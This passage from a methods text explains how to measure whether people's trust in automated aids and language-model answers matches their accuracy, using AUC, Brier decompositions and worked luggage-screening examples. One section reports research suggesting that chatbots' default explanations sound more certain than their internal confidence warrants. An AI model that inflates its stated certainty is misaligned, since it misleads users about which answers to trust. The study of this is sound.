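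Measuring discrimination, which is resolution at the level of single outputs, requires each person to judge many of the system's outputs and the researcher to know which were right. The system's overall capability can stay the same. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, for instance, 418 people in the UK each evaluated 15 cases with a program that classifies skin lesions and explains its answers. Separate judgements like these can show whether people trust right outputs more than wrong ones, which a single rating of the whole program can't.

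### Telling better systems from worse ones

With some experience, people can often tell which of several systems is more accurate. Yu and colleagues (2019) had people use simple decision aids of different accuracy. Users began with different levels of trust, but over repeated interactions their trust came close to the system's accuracy. It rose when the system was more than 70% accurate and fell when accuracy was lower. Users could also estimate how well the systems performed and judge which were more accurate.

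Lucas and colleagues report that users are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability than to small ones. Chance may partly explain this. If someone sees 20 outputs from an aid that is right 80% of the time and 20 from one that is right 90% of the time, the worse aid will do at least as well as the better one in about a quarter of such comparisons. If the worse aid is right only 60% of the time, this will happen in fewer than 2% of them. A person who fails to distinguish the 80% aid from the 90% aid after 20 outputs of each may therefore be reading the evidence correctly.

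A flat slope can also be reasonable when evidence is scarce. Suppose a new user expects any aid to be right 75% of the time and gives that expectation as much weight as ten observed outputs. After the user sees ten outputs from each of the four versions of the X-ray aid, their estimates would average 67.5%, 72.5%, 77.5% and 82.5%. The slope would be only 0.5, although the user has made no mistake. After 40 outputs from each version, the slope would be 0.8. Before blaming users or the display for poor resolution, an assessor should therefore find out how much of the system's work the users have seen.

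Missing some of the errors also flattens the slope, but it makes the user overestimate all four versions. If the user watched each version for a long time but noticed only half of its errors, the 60% version would seem to be right 80% of the time and the 90% version 95%. The slope would again be 0.5, but the user would overestimate the versions by 5 to 20 points. The user with too little experience, by contrast, overestimates the weak versions and underestimates the strong ones, and is right on average.

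Researchers can tell these two problems apart only if they measure resolution and calibration separately and vary both experience and the visibility of errors. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, 2026) reports a study with this design. Users estimated the reliability of an automated decision aid. The researchers varied users' exposure to the aid and how noticeable its errors were, and they assessed users' sensitivity to differences in reliability separately from their calibration.

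### Do trusting people adjust better?

Lee and See suggested that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust. They based this partly on research on interpersonal trust, in which people with a strong tendency to trust predicted others' trustworthiness better than people with a weak one.

Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso tested this idea in *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014). They asked 225 people to search 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an automated aid. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 80% for one group, rose from 60% to 80% for another, and stayed at 80% for the rest. Pop and colleagues also measured how much each person expected automation to be trustworthy.

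As conjectured, people who expected automation to be trustworthy were more sensitive to changes in reliability, both upwards and downwards. This is evidence against the common assumption that trusting people simply trust too much. If that were all, they would have responded readily to improvements but slowly to declines.

The explanation seems to be what people blame for errors. When Pop and colleagues manipulated what participants believed caused the aid's errors, the difference between trusting and less trusting people disappeared. They conclude that blaming errors on something outside the automation helps people understand which tasks and situations make it more or less reliable.

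For example, an officer who thinks the aid missed a knife because the bag was crowded can learn to trust it less on crowded bags, whereas an officer who thinks the aid is just bad will trust it less overall. But the first officer's explanation helps only if it is true. If the aid misses knives just as often in uncrowded bags, that officer will trust it too much on those bags.

The study is better evidence of how much people adjusted than of how consistently they did, because no group experienced more than two levels of reliability. People can also be sensitive to change without ending up at the right level. All three groups finished with an aid that was 80% reliable, so fully calibrated people should have finished with the same expectation of it, wherever they began.

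Using a personality questionnaire to predict who will adjust well to a particular system would also be unwise. Pop and colleagues removed the advantage that trusting people had by changing how participants explained errors, which suggests that the advantage is not a fixed trait. A decade later, *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) still described the links between personal characteristics and changes in trust as not fully explored.

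### Does adjusting trust improve performance?

Researchers care about resolution largely because they expect people who have it to work better with automation. Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, put this expectation to the test, again using an X-ray screening task with an automated aid. They compared three measures with how well people performed:

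- Perceptual accuracy is how closely a person's estimate of the aid's reliability matches its actual reliability.
- Perceptual sensitivity is how far that estimate changes when the aid's reliability changes.
- Trust sensitivity is how far the person's trust changes when the aid's reliability changes.

Perceptual accuracy measures calibration, although it concerns a belief about the aid and not trust. The two sensitivity measures are closer to a slope. Separating these two is useful because a person may notice that an aid has become less reliable and still feel much the same about it. Someone who never noticed the decline needs better information about performance, which a person who noticed and didn't adjust already has.

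Together, the three measures explained little of the variation in performance. They can still be useful, but this limits what an assessor can conclude from them. How well a person screens luggage with an aid also depends on how well they can find weapons themselves and whether they act on their trust. For example, an officer who correctly distrusts a poor aid but can't recognise a dismantled gun will still miss it.

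Merritt and colleagues' definition of sensitivity may also weaken its link with performance. Wischnewski and colleagues quote their warning that people with very high trust sensitivity might overreact to changes in reliability and so decide poorly when to rely on the aid. If too little and too much sensitivity both harm performance, the best performers will have moderate sensitivity, and a measure that treats more sensitivity as better will predict performance badly. A researcher who measures trust as an expected percentage can avoid this by scoring how far each person's slope is from 1.

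### Scoring trust in single outputs

A user who knows only that an aid is right 80% of the time can't tell which 20% of its outputs to reject. To reject the wrong outputs, the user must trust them less than the right ones.

The usual measure of this ability is the AUC, or area under the curve. The name refers to a graph that researchers plot when they evaluate diagnostic tests, but the number has a simpler meaning. Take every possible pair of one right output and one wrong output. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the person trusted the right output more, with ties counting as half:

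AUC = (pairs with more trust in the right output + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

An AUC of 1 means the person trusted every right output more than every wrong one, and guessing would produce 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the person tended to trust the wrong outputs more. Psychologists use similar measures of how well people's confidence in their own answers separates the right ones from the wrong ones.

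The doctor whose expected calibration error was only 7 points rated 40 outputs at 60 (28 of them right), 40 at 80 (32 right) and 20 at 95 (16 right). Pairing each of the 76 right outputs with each of the 24 wrong ones gives 1,824 pairs. The doctor trusted the right output more in 704 pairs and gave equal ratings in 656. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (704 + 328) ÷ 1,824, or 0.57, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

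Like a correlation, the AUC depends on the order of the ratings but not on the distance between them. A doctor who rated every right output at 52 and every wrong one at 51 would have a perfect AUC, but might well treat all the outputs alike. It therefore helps to also report the difference between mean trust in right outputs and in wrong ones, which is the equivalent of the slope for single outputs. For the doctor who gave ratings of 60, 80 and 95, the means are 75.8 and 72.5, a difference of only 3.3 points.

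The AUC becomes less precise as a system improves, because there are fewer wrong outputs to judge. Suppose a person's true AUC is 0.6 and they judge 40 outputs. If 18 are wrong, the standard error is about 0.09. If only 4 are wrong, it is about 0.14, so the measured AUC could easily fall anywhere between 0.46 and 0.74. Researchers who study an accurate system have to collect many more judgements or choose cases that the system often gets wrong.

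Researchers should calculate the AUC for each person before averaging. Suppose one user rates every output at 90, another rates every output at 50, and the first receives easier questions. If a researcher pools their ratings, correct outputs will have a higher average trust rating, even though neither user rated correct outputs higher than incorrect ones.

### People's judgements of answers from language models

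*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured discrimination for answers from language models, the programs behind chatbots. In the study, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and, in most cases, its explanation. They estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which the participants could not see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For short trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its proposed answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". They chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so there were plenty of wrong answers to judge.

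In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the explanations that the models produced by default:

| Model | Questions | Answers right | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short answers | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Given one right answer and one wrong answer, people would give the right one the higher estimate about 59 or 60 times in 100. The model's own confidence would be higher for the right answer 75 to 78 times. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. It shows that the models' confidence contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and that this information did not reach the people reading the explanations.

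Participants' knowledge of the subject did not make up for the loss. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. With GPT-3.5, participants who rated their own expertise in a topic above 50% had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, with no good evidence of a real difference. Specialists judging answers in their own field might do much better.

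These participants had a harder task than the people who judged whole systems in the study by Yu and colleagues. People who use a system repeatedly can learn how often it succeeds, but someone judging a single answer has only the answer, its explanation and what they already know. Good resolution between systems is therefore no evidence that a person can pick out a system's errors, so an assessor has to test the two separately.

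The models are now several generations old, and their accuracy was low, partly because the researchers chose so many questions the models were unsure about. The figures should not be applied to the models of 2026, which are far more accurate and may express uncertainty differently. The study is better evidence of how a discrimination gap can arise than of its size today.

### Longer explanations and more honest wording

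In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations to find out what people were relying on. They had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, and they varied the length. The long explanations for GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was, without reasons.

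Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and the statement of certainty. The statistical analysis found moderate evidence of no difference. The researchers suggest that people processed the explanations shallowly and treated length as a sign of quality.

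If a company lengthened its chatbot's explanations and then surveyed users only about their trust, it would find that trust had risen and could easily mistake this for an improvement. If users had previously distrusted the model, the trust gap might even shrink. But users would be no better at spotting wrong answers, and they would have more confidence in those answers too.

Statements of certainty also strongly affected people's estimates. Unlike length, certainty can be informative if the wording reflects how likely the answer is to be right. The wording in this experiment did not, because each question appeared with all three levels of certainty across different participants. Participants could therefore see an answer worded as certain when the model's internal confidence in it was low.

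To estimate the effect of more honest wording, the researchers reanalyzed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For all three models, people's estimates distinguished right from wrong answers better in these cases than with the default explanations. The calibration gap also narrowed. Both improved because matched wording lowered people's confidence specifically in the answers most likely to be wrong.

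This was a simulation, however, and no participant used a model whose wording was consistently honest. People who did might learn to pay more attention to the wording, which could increase the benefit. But if users depend entirely on the wording, they can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better than the model does. In roughly a quarter of pairs, the models' confidence was higher for the wrong answer than for the right one, and honest wording would mislead people in those cases.

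Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why default explanations sounded more certain than the models' internal confidence warranted. One is that developers train models partly on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, it may generate the text that best fits that answer, making an assertive case for it. The experiments tested neither possibility.

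When the wording matched the model's confidence, participants were better at recognising which multiple-choice answers were likely to be wrong, but their own answers were no more accurate. They knew too little about the subjects to correct the errors. Recognising a likely error is useful to someone who can look the answer up, ask a colleague or leave the question open, so an assessor should ask what users can do once they suspect an error.

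## Why trust that is right on average can be wrong in every case

The simplest way for a user to handle a likely error is to do that part of the work without the system. Suppose an aid helps airport security officers check X-ray images of luggage. It is right on 95% of images when the task is finding guns (task A) and on 55% when the task is finding explosives (task B). Each task makes up half the images, so the aid is right on 75% overall. An officer working alone is right on 70% of images in either task.

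Emma expects the aid to be right on 75% of images in both tasks. Her trust gap is −20 on task A and +20 on task B, so her signed mean gap is zero. Her expected calibration error is also zero, because her identical expectations put all the aid's outputs into one group, of which 75% are right. Both measures therefore indicate perfect calibration, although she misjudges the aid's accuracy by 20 points on each task.

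Suppose officers rely on the aid whenever their trust in it exceeds their own accuracy. Emma's trust is 75 on both tasks and her own accuracy is 70, so she always relies on the aid. In 1,000 images, 500 for each task, she gets 475 right on task A (guns) and 275 on task B (explosives), or 75% overall. Felix trusts the aid at 95 on task A and 55 on task B, so he relies on it for guns and looks for explosives himself. He gets 475 and 350 right, or 82.5%. Felix makes 75 fewer mistakes than Emma, although they have the same mean trust, mean gap and expected calibration error.

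Emma's pattern is well known in forecasting. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, use the term "base rate judge" for someone who always reports how often an event happens overall. Users of automation can do the same. Keller and Rice found people forming one overall estimate of reliability for separate aids.

With real data, Emma may even have a lower calibration error than Felix. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, under existing measures, always reporting the base rate can produce a lower calibration error than reporting the true probability in each case. Sampling error causes this. If each officer judges 50 images per task, Felix's expected calibration error will be about 4 points on average from chance alone. Emma's will be about 3, because all her outputs fall into one larger group.

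### Three sources of error in trust

Squaring the gaps before averaging them keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling. The resulting average also splits into parts that correspond roughly to Lee and See's dimensions.

The derivation takes three steps. The average of any set of squared numbers equals the square of their mean plus their variance, so the mean squared gap is the squared mean gap plus the variance of the gaps. Each gap is trust minus capability, and the variance of a difference is the two variances added together, minus twice the product of the correlation and the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives:

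Mean squared gap = (mean trust − mean capability)² + (SD of trust − SD of capability)² + 2 × SD of trust × SD of capability × (1 − correlation)

SD stands for standard deviation. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proves this identity for the predictions of machine learning models, but it holds for any two lists of paired numbers. Two more officers show what each term does. Grace trusts the aid at 85 on task A and 45 on task B. Henry has the tasks the wrong way round and trusts it at 55 on task A and 95 on task B.

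| Officer | Trust on A, B | Means | Spreads | Correlation | Mean squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 75, 75 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Felix | 95, 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grace | 85, 45 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Henry | 55, 95 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

The difference in means is calibration towards the system as a whole, and it is the only part that the signed mean gap measures. The difference in spreads is resolution in the sense of how much trust varies compared with capability. Emma's trust has no spread, while capability has a standard deviation of 20. The correlation term is large when trust varies in the wrong places. Emma's trust never changes, so its correlation with capability can't be calculated, but the term is zero for her because it is zero whenever either spread is zero.

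Specificity affects both the spread and the correlation terms. These terms reflect functional specificity when the researcher compares functions, and temporal specificity when the researcher compares moments or situations. Trust is calibrated to each task separately only if all three terms are zero.

The last two terms both contribute to the mean squared gap of Ben, the officer who rated four versions of an aid. His gap is 125, with 21 from too much spread and 104 from imperfect correlation. He would have had the same mean squared gap if he had rated all four versions at 75.

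So encouraging people to vary their trust more can make it less accurate. If the mean and spread of a person's trust match those of the system's capability, varied trust has a smaller squared error than flat trust at the same mean only when its correlation with capability is above 0.5. Someone with little idea where a system is weak does better to keep their trust fairly flat until they know more.

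The overall error can also fall while the correlation stays the same. Yan and colleagues observed this in models whose error kept falling during training after the correlation had stopped rising. They explain that a model can reduce its error mainly by adjusting the mean and scale of its predictions. A training course could similarly correct officers' average trust without teaching them where the aid fails. A researcher who reported only the overall error would record an improvement in both cases.

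### Murphy's partition of the Brier score

The squared-gap formula requires a known capability for each task, but researchers often know only whether each output was right or wrong. In that case they can use the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for forecasts in 1950. They express trust as a fraction, count a right output as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and average the squared differences between trust and outcome. Lower scores are better.

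The meteorologist Allan Murphy split this score into three terms in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973):

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas. In terms of trust, they are:

- Reliability = sum over trust levels of share of outputs × (share right at that level − trust)²
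- Resolution = sum over trust levels of share of outputs × (share right at that level − overall share right)²
- Uncertainty = overall share right × (1 − overall share right)

"Reliability" here means miscalibration, not how reliable the aid is, so zero is best. Uncertainty depends only on the aid's overall accuracy, so it is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 for every officer. The table also includes Iris, whose trust in the aid is 76 on task A and 74 on task B.

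| Officer | Trust on A, B | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 75, 75 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Felix | 95, 55 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.1475 |
| Grace | 85, 45 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.1575 |
| Henry | 55, 95 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.3075 |
| Iris | 76, 74 | 0.0361 | 0.04 | 0.1836 |

Emma and Felix both have perfect reliability, so the whole difference between their scores comes from resolution. That difference corresponds to 75 mistakes in every 1,000 images, although it looks small. Merkle and Hartman warn that the sizes of these terms are often hard to interpret.

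The two derivations agree. Even Felix, who knows the aid's accuracy on each task exactly, has a Brier score of 0.1475, because he can't tell whether any particular output is right. Subtracting 0.1475 from the other scores leaves each officer's mean squared gap, in fractions instead of percentage points. Emma's is 0.04, or 400 in squared percentage points. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) would call Emma's 0.04 "grouping loss", the error that arises when cases with different true probabilities receive the same confidence score.

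### Two meanings of "resolution"

Felix, Grace, Henry and Iris all have the same resolution in Murphy's sense, but they differ by Lee and See's definition. Iris's trust differs by only 2 points between tasks on which the aid's capability differs by 40, which is a clear case of poor resolution in Lee and See's sense. Henry trusts the aid most on the tasks it performs worst.

Siegert shows that Murphy's resolution term equals the improvement over always reporting the base rate, after the researcher has replaced each forecast with how often the event followed it. For Iris, 76 would become 95 and 74 would become 55. For Henry, 55 would become 95 and 95 would become 55. After this correction, both would have the same trust ratings as Felix. Murphy's resolution therefore measures how much a researcher could learn from a person's ratings, even if the person expresses that information badly or backwards.

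Lee and See's resolution concerns the trust a person actually has. Iris's poor resolution in their sense appears as poor reliability in Murphy's partition, so a reader who sees a claim of "good resolution" has to check which meaning the researcher intended. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) makes this confusion less likely by calling Murphy's reliability and resolution "miscalibration" and "discrimination".

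Murphy's term also depends on what the researcher compares people with. Siegert argues that the overall average is often a poor benchmark when a better forecast is easily available. For forecasts of European summer temperatures, changing the benchmark from the long-run average to a forecast based on the previous year's temperature nearly halved the measured resolution. If the aid's manual lists its accuracy on each task, Felix may have read it there. A researcher who wants to know what Felix learned from experience should compare him with the manual, not with Emma.

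Murphy's distinction helps in choosing a remedy. A statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability, as Zhu and Ebert explain, but it can't fix resolution. Someone who knew Grace's habits could add 10 points to each of her estimates to get Felix's. No adjustment to Emma's 75 will separate guns from explosives, because that number contains no information about the difference.

An AI system's confidence in its answers can also match its accuracy on average without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recalibrated a language model's confidence and used it to decide which questions to pass to people. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%, partly because the model's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers.

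Psychologists have applied Murphy's partition to people's confidence in their own judgements. In *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments* (Baranski and Petrusic, 1994), participants compared small distances on a screen and rated how sure they were. They were underconfident on easy comparisons and overconfident on hard ones, so their confidence, like Emma's trust, varied less than it should have. In another experiment in the paper, telling people after each difficult trial whether they had been right improved resolution but not calibration. These results concern confidence in oneself and may not carry over to trust in a machine, but they show that calibration and resolution can change separately in practice.

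### When a trust gap does no harm

Grace underestimates the aid's accuracy by 10 points on both tasks, so her expected calibration error is 10, while Emma's is zero. But Grace still relies on the aid for task A, where she rates its accuracy at 85% and her own is 70%, and does task B herself, where she rates the aid at only 45%. She reaches 82.5%, the same as Felix. Ranking officers by calibration error would put Emma first and Grace well behind her, although Grace makes 75 fewer mistakes than Emma.

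*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) gives the general rule that miscalibration makes a decision worse only when the stated and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of the point where the decision changes. How much worse depends on how far the true probability is from that point. Here the decision changes at 70, the officer's own accuracy. Grace's errors don't change it, because her 85 and the true 95 are both above 70, and her 45 and the true 55 are both below.

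We can calculate the effect of Emma's error by applying the same arithmetic to each task. On task A, she relies on the aid as she should. On task B, her trust of 75 is above 70, so she relies on the aid even though its accuracy of 55 is below 70. She therefore loses 15 points on half the images, or 7.5 points overall.

But Grace is partly lucky. If she were right on 90% of images working alone, she would stop using the aid for task A, where it is right on 95%. If she were right on only 50%, she would refuse its help on task B, where it would be slightly more accurate than she is. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* proves that only a calibrated score avoids such losses whatever the decision point. This is a good reason to care about calibration when people with different skills will use a system.

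The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) include the result that calibration also supports optimal decisions. Emma doesn't distinguish between the tasks, so her best choice is to rely on the aid everywhere, since 75% is better than 70%. Her calibration helps her make the best use of what she knows, but she can't learn from it that guns and explosives are different.

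### When resolution has no value

How much Emma would gain from knowing the difference depends on how good she is without the aid. The table compares the best single rule for all images, which is what Emma would follow, with Felix's choice for each task:

| Officer's own accuracy | One rule for all images | A choice for each task | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 60% | 75% | 77.5% | 2.5 |
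| 70% | 75% | 82.5% | 7.5 |
| 75% | 75% | 85% | 10 |
| 80% | 80% | 87.5% | 7.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 92.5% | 2.5 |
| 97% | 97% | 97% | 0 |

An officer whose own accuracy is below 55% should use the aid for everything, and one whose accuracy is above 95% should never use it. Knowing that the aid is better at finding guns doesn't change when either officer should rely on it, though it might help them decide which images to send to a colleague. Between 55% and 95%, resolution does affect the choice, and it helps most when the officer is as accurate as the aid is on average.

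Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove general versions of these points. In their model, the result for each kind of case lies between what the person and the algorithm would achieve alone. The team cannot beat both if one of them is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, or if the person gives the algorithm the same weight in every case, as Emma does.

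They also use invented figures to show that an average level of reliance reveals little. A doctor grades the severity of a disease and is wrong by 0.75 grades on average, while an algorithm is wrong by 0.5. In two scenarios, the doctor gives equal weight on average to their own grade and the algorithm's. When the doctor relies more on the algorithm in the cases where it is worse, the average error is 0.79, higher than either alone. When the doctor relies more on it where it is better, the error is 0.53. In a third scenario, with the same weights but larger differences between the two kinds of case, the error is 0.45, lower than either alone.

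An officer's own accuracy may also differ between tasks. Suppose an officer is right on 98% of images when looking for guns and 50% when looking for explosives. This officer should look for guns alone and use the aid for explosives, where it is weak but still more accurate than the officer. Copying Felix would give 72.5% overall, less than the 74% the officer would get working alone. People therefore need to compare the aid's capability with their own on each task, and accurate trust tells them only about the aid's.

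Resolution had little value in some experiments and a great deal in others. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed a study by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained very little by choosing between the AI's judgement and their own.

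Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school entrance test, helped by an AI about as accurate as they were. Guo and colleagues separated two causes of lost performance. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong questions. In the luggage example, an officer who used the aid for a random half of the images would rely on it as often as Felix but would be right on only 72.5%, and the whole 10-point shortfall would be discrimination loss.

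Participants in the law test experiment followed the AI more often than was ideal, and Bansal and colleagues had suggested that over-reliance was why explanations did not help. In the reanalysis, however, following the AI too often hurt participants' performance very little, and much less than following it on the wrong questions. Participants therefore needed help recognising when the AI was likely to be wrong, and advice to trust it less would have done little good.

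The size of the discrimination loss is less certain than its importance. The main analysis compares participants with an ideal user who has hindsight about each question, which exaggerates what anyone could have achieved. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with a more cautious benchmark.

### How finely to divide the work

Felix's trust may be wrong too. Perhaps the aid finds guns in 100% of half-empty bags and 90% of full ones, so his 95 is too low for the first kind and too high for the second. In a medical example from Perez-Lebel and colleagues, a classifier assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group of people, and 60% of them have it, so the classifier is calibrated. But the group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do.

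This argument sets a standard nobody could meet if it is applied to single outputs. Each output is either right or wrong, so any trust between 0 and 100 is "wrong" about it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that guarantees for individual cases are impossible in general. They and others instead split cases into subgroups, which can reveal errors that calibration hides. This gives only a minimum for the size of those errors, because differences within each subgroup remain hidden.

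Whether Emma is at fault therefore depends on what she can know. If the screen shows which task each image belongs to, she could learn to treat the tasks differently, and her trust of 75 is a failure of resolution. If nothing distinguishes the images until someone opens the bag, 75 is the best estimate she could make, and the fault lies in the information available to her.

A researcher should therefore divide the work into conditions that users can recognise before they decide whether to rely on the system. If the system's answers vary, dividing the work by question or image may still not be enough. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) points out that an AI's average accuracy on a question omits information about its particular responses. A worker may spot an obviously bad answer to a question that the AI usually gets right.

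### Averages over people and over time

Averaging over people can hide errors even when a system is equally accurate on every task. Suppose the aid is right on 75% of images in both tasks, and half the officers have a trust score of 95 and half a score of 55. Their mean trust is 75, so the mean signed gap between trust and accuracy is zero, but every officer's trust is off by 20 points.

The mean squared gap is 400, as it was for Emma, but here it arises because trust varies while capability stays the same, the reverse of Emma's case. Expected calibration error, which was zero for Emma, is 20 here if the researcher pools the officers' judgements, because those who trust the aid at 95 and those who trust it at 55 form separate groups.

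If the officers are right on 70% of images alone, those who trust the aid at 55 lose 5 percentage points of accuracy by not using it, while those who trust it at 95 are right to use it but overestimate its accuracy. If the officers are right on 80% alone, those who trust the aid at 95 lose 5 points by using it. A campaign to raise or lower everyone's trust would move half the officers' trust further from the aid's actual accuracy.

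Ding and colleagues recorded chatbot sessions that show how opposite errors can offset each other in a total. Across all the sessions, they classified 55 steps as overtrust, 48 as distrust and 41 as well calibrated, which suggests no strong tendency either way. But non-experts doing financial tasks overtrusted the chatbot on 20 of 27 steps and were never well calibrated, while non-experts doing legal tasks distrusted it on 12 of 18. The study was small and had measurement problems, so these figures are weak evidence about financial or legal users in general.

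Averaging over people can hide misplaced trust even when the researcher breaks the results down by task. In the earlier example, the aid is right on 95% of images for task A and 55% for task B. If half the officers are like Felix and half like Henry, their average trust is 75 on both tasks, so the group looks like a team of Emmas even though nobody's trust is flat. Half the officers need no help, while the other half trust the aid more on the task where it is less accurate. Henry uses the aid only for explosives and is right on just 62.5% of images, which is worse than if he had never used it.

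Average trust can also look right on each task when individual officers' trust is wrong. If half the officers trust the aid at 95 on task B and half at 15, their mean trust is 55, but the officers at 95 will still use the aid for explosives.

The same problem can arise over time. Suppose the aid is right on 95% of images in the morning and 55% in the afternoon, when the scanner overheats. An officer who trusts it at 75 all day repeats Emma's mistake. An officer whose trust follows the changes but lags half a day behind, like Henry, trusts it at 55 in the morning and 95 in the afternoon. Over a week, this officer's mean gap between trust and accuracy is close to zero, yet the officer would have done better to ignore the aid.

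Comparing a single trust rating with an average over time can also make correct trust look wrong. If an officer correctly trusts the aid at 55 at the end of the afternoon, a researcher who compares that rating with the aid's accuracy over the whole day will find that the officer appears to trust it 20 points too little.

### What a report of trust calibration should include

A reader who sees only a mean gap or a calibration error cannot tell Emma from Felix. Four further results would let the reader do so:

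- A breakdown by condition gives trust and capability for each task or situation that users can recognise, with the number of outputs in each. Emma's gaps of −20 and +20 would then be visible. With 50 images per task, the standard error of the aid's measured accuracy is about 3 points on task A and 7 on task B, so gaps of 20 would stand out.
- The spread of trust needs two figures, one for how much each person's trust varies between conditions and one for how much people differ from each other. The reader can compare the first with the spread of capability. Emma's trust has a spread of 0 where capability has a spread of 20. For the officers divided between 95 and 55, the spread between people is 20, although they all use the same aid.
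- A measure of discrimination, such as the AUC that Steyvers and colleagues used for language models, is 0.5 for Emma and 0.77 for Felix. Felix can't do better by knowing the tasks alone, because he trusts all outputs within a task equally. Iris's AUC is also 0.77, but the difference in mean trust between right and wrong outputs is 21 points for Felix and only 1 for Iris.
- Results per person, such as a graph with one line for each officer's trust across the conditions, separate a team of Emmas from a mixture of Felixes and Henrys.

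If researchers also measure how well people perform each task without the aid, readers can work out which gaps matter. Grace's 10-point gaps do not lower her overall accuracy when she is right on 70% of images without the aid, but the same gaps would lower it by 2.5 points if she were right on 90%.

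## Testing whether trust is specific to functions and components

To test whether someone judges two equally reliable functions separately, researchers make one less reliable, leave the other alone, and check whether trust in the unchanged function shifts. A breakdown by condition can show only that the person trusts both functions equally, which could happen whether or not they judged each one separately.

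### The standard test

In the standard test, people work with a system that has several automated components and rate their trust in each. Researchers then make one component unreliable. People work with the system again and re-rate their trust in every component. Researchers usually record how often people use each component too, since trust and use can differ.

Suppose drivers' average trust starts at 80 for both lane keeping and cruise control, and lane keeping then becomes unreliable:

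| Pattern | Trust in lane keeping, before and after | Trust in cruise control, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Component-specific trust | 80, 50 | 80, 80 |
| System-wide trust, complete | 80, 65 | 80, 65 |
| System-wide trust, partial | 80, 55 | 80, 70 |

When trust is component-specific, failures of lane keeping change trust in lane keeping only. When trust is completely system-wide, these failures reduce trust in lane keeping and cruise control equally. When trust is partly component-specific, drivers trust lane keeping less than cruise control, but they also trust cruise control less than before, even though it still works just as well.

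Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, count any spread from one component to another as system-wide trust, so they give the partial pattern the same label as the complete one. It is more informative to divide the change in trust in the unchanged component by the change in trust in the failing one. This ratio is 0 for the first row of the table, 1 for the second and 0.4 (10/25) for the third.

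These ratios are valid only if trust would have stayed at 80 without any failures. Trust may rise as people gain experience, so the researchers need a control group that works for just as long with components that all stay reliable. Suppose trust in cruise control rose from 80 to 90 in that group but stayed at 80 for the drivers in the first row. The failures would then have lowered those drivers' trust in cruise control by 10 points, so the loss of trust that looked component-specific would be partly system-wide.

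### Process plants, gauges and drones

Early evidence suggested that operators' trust is specific to components but not to the functions within them. Muir and Moray had operators supervise a simulated industrial process. Distrust in one function of an automatic component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but did not extend to an independent component in the same system or to other systems. Lee and Moray, who used a simulated pasteurisation plant, also found that trust in one subsystem could change without trust in the others changing.

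Later researchers, working mostly with aviation tasks, found the opposite. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people monitor two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying an unmanned aircraft. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of reliability for the whole system, rather than evaluate each aid independently.

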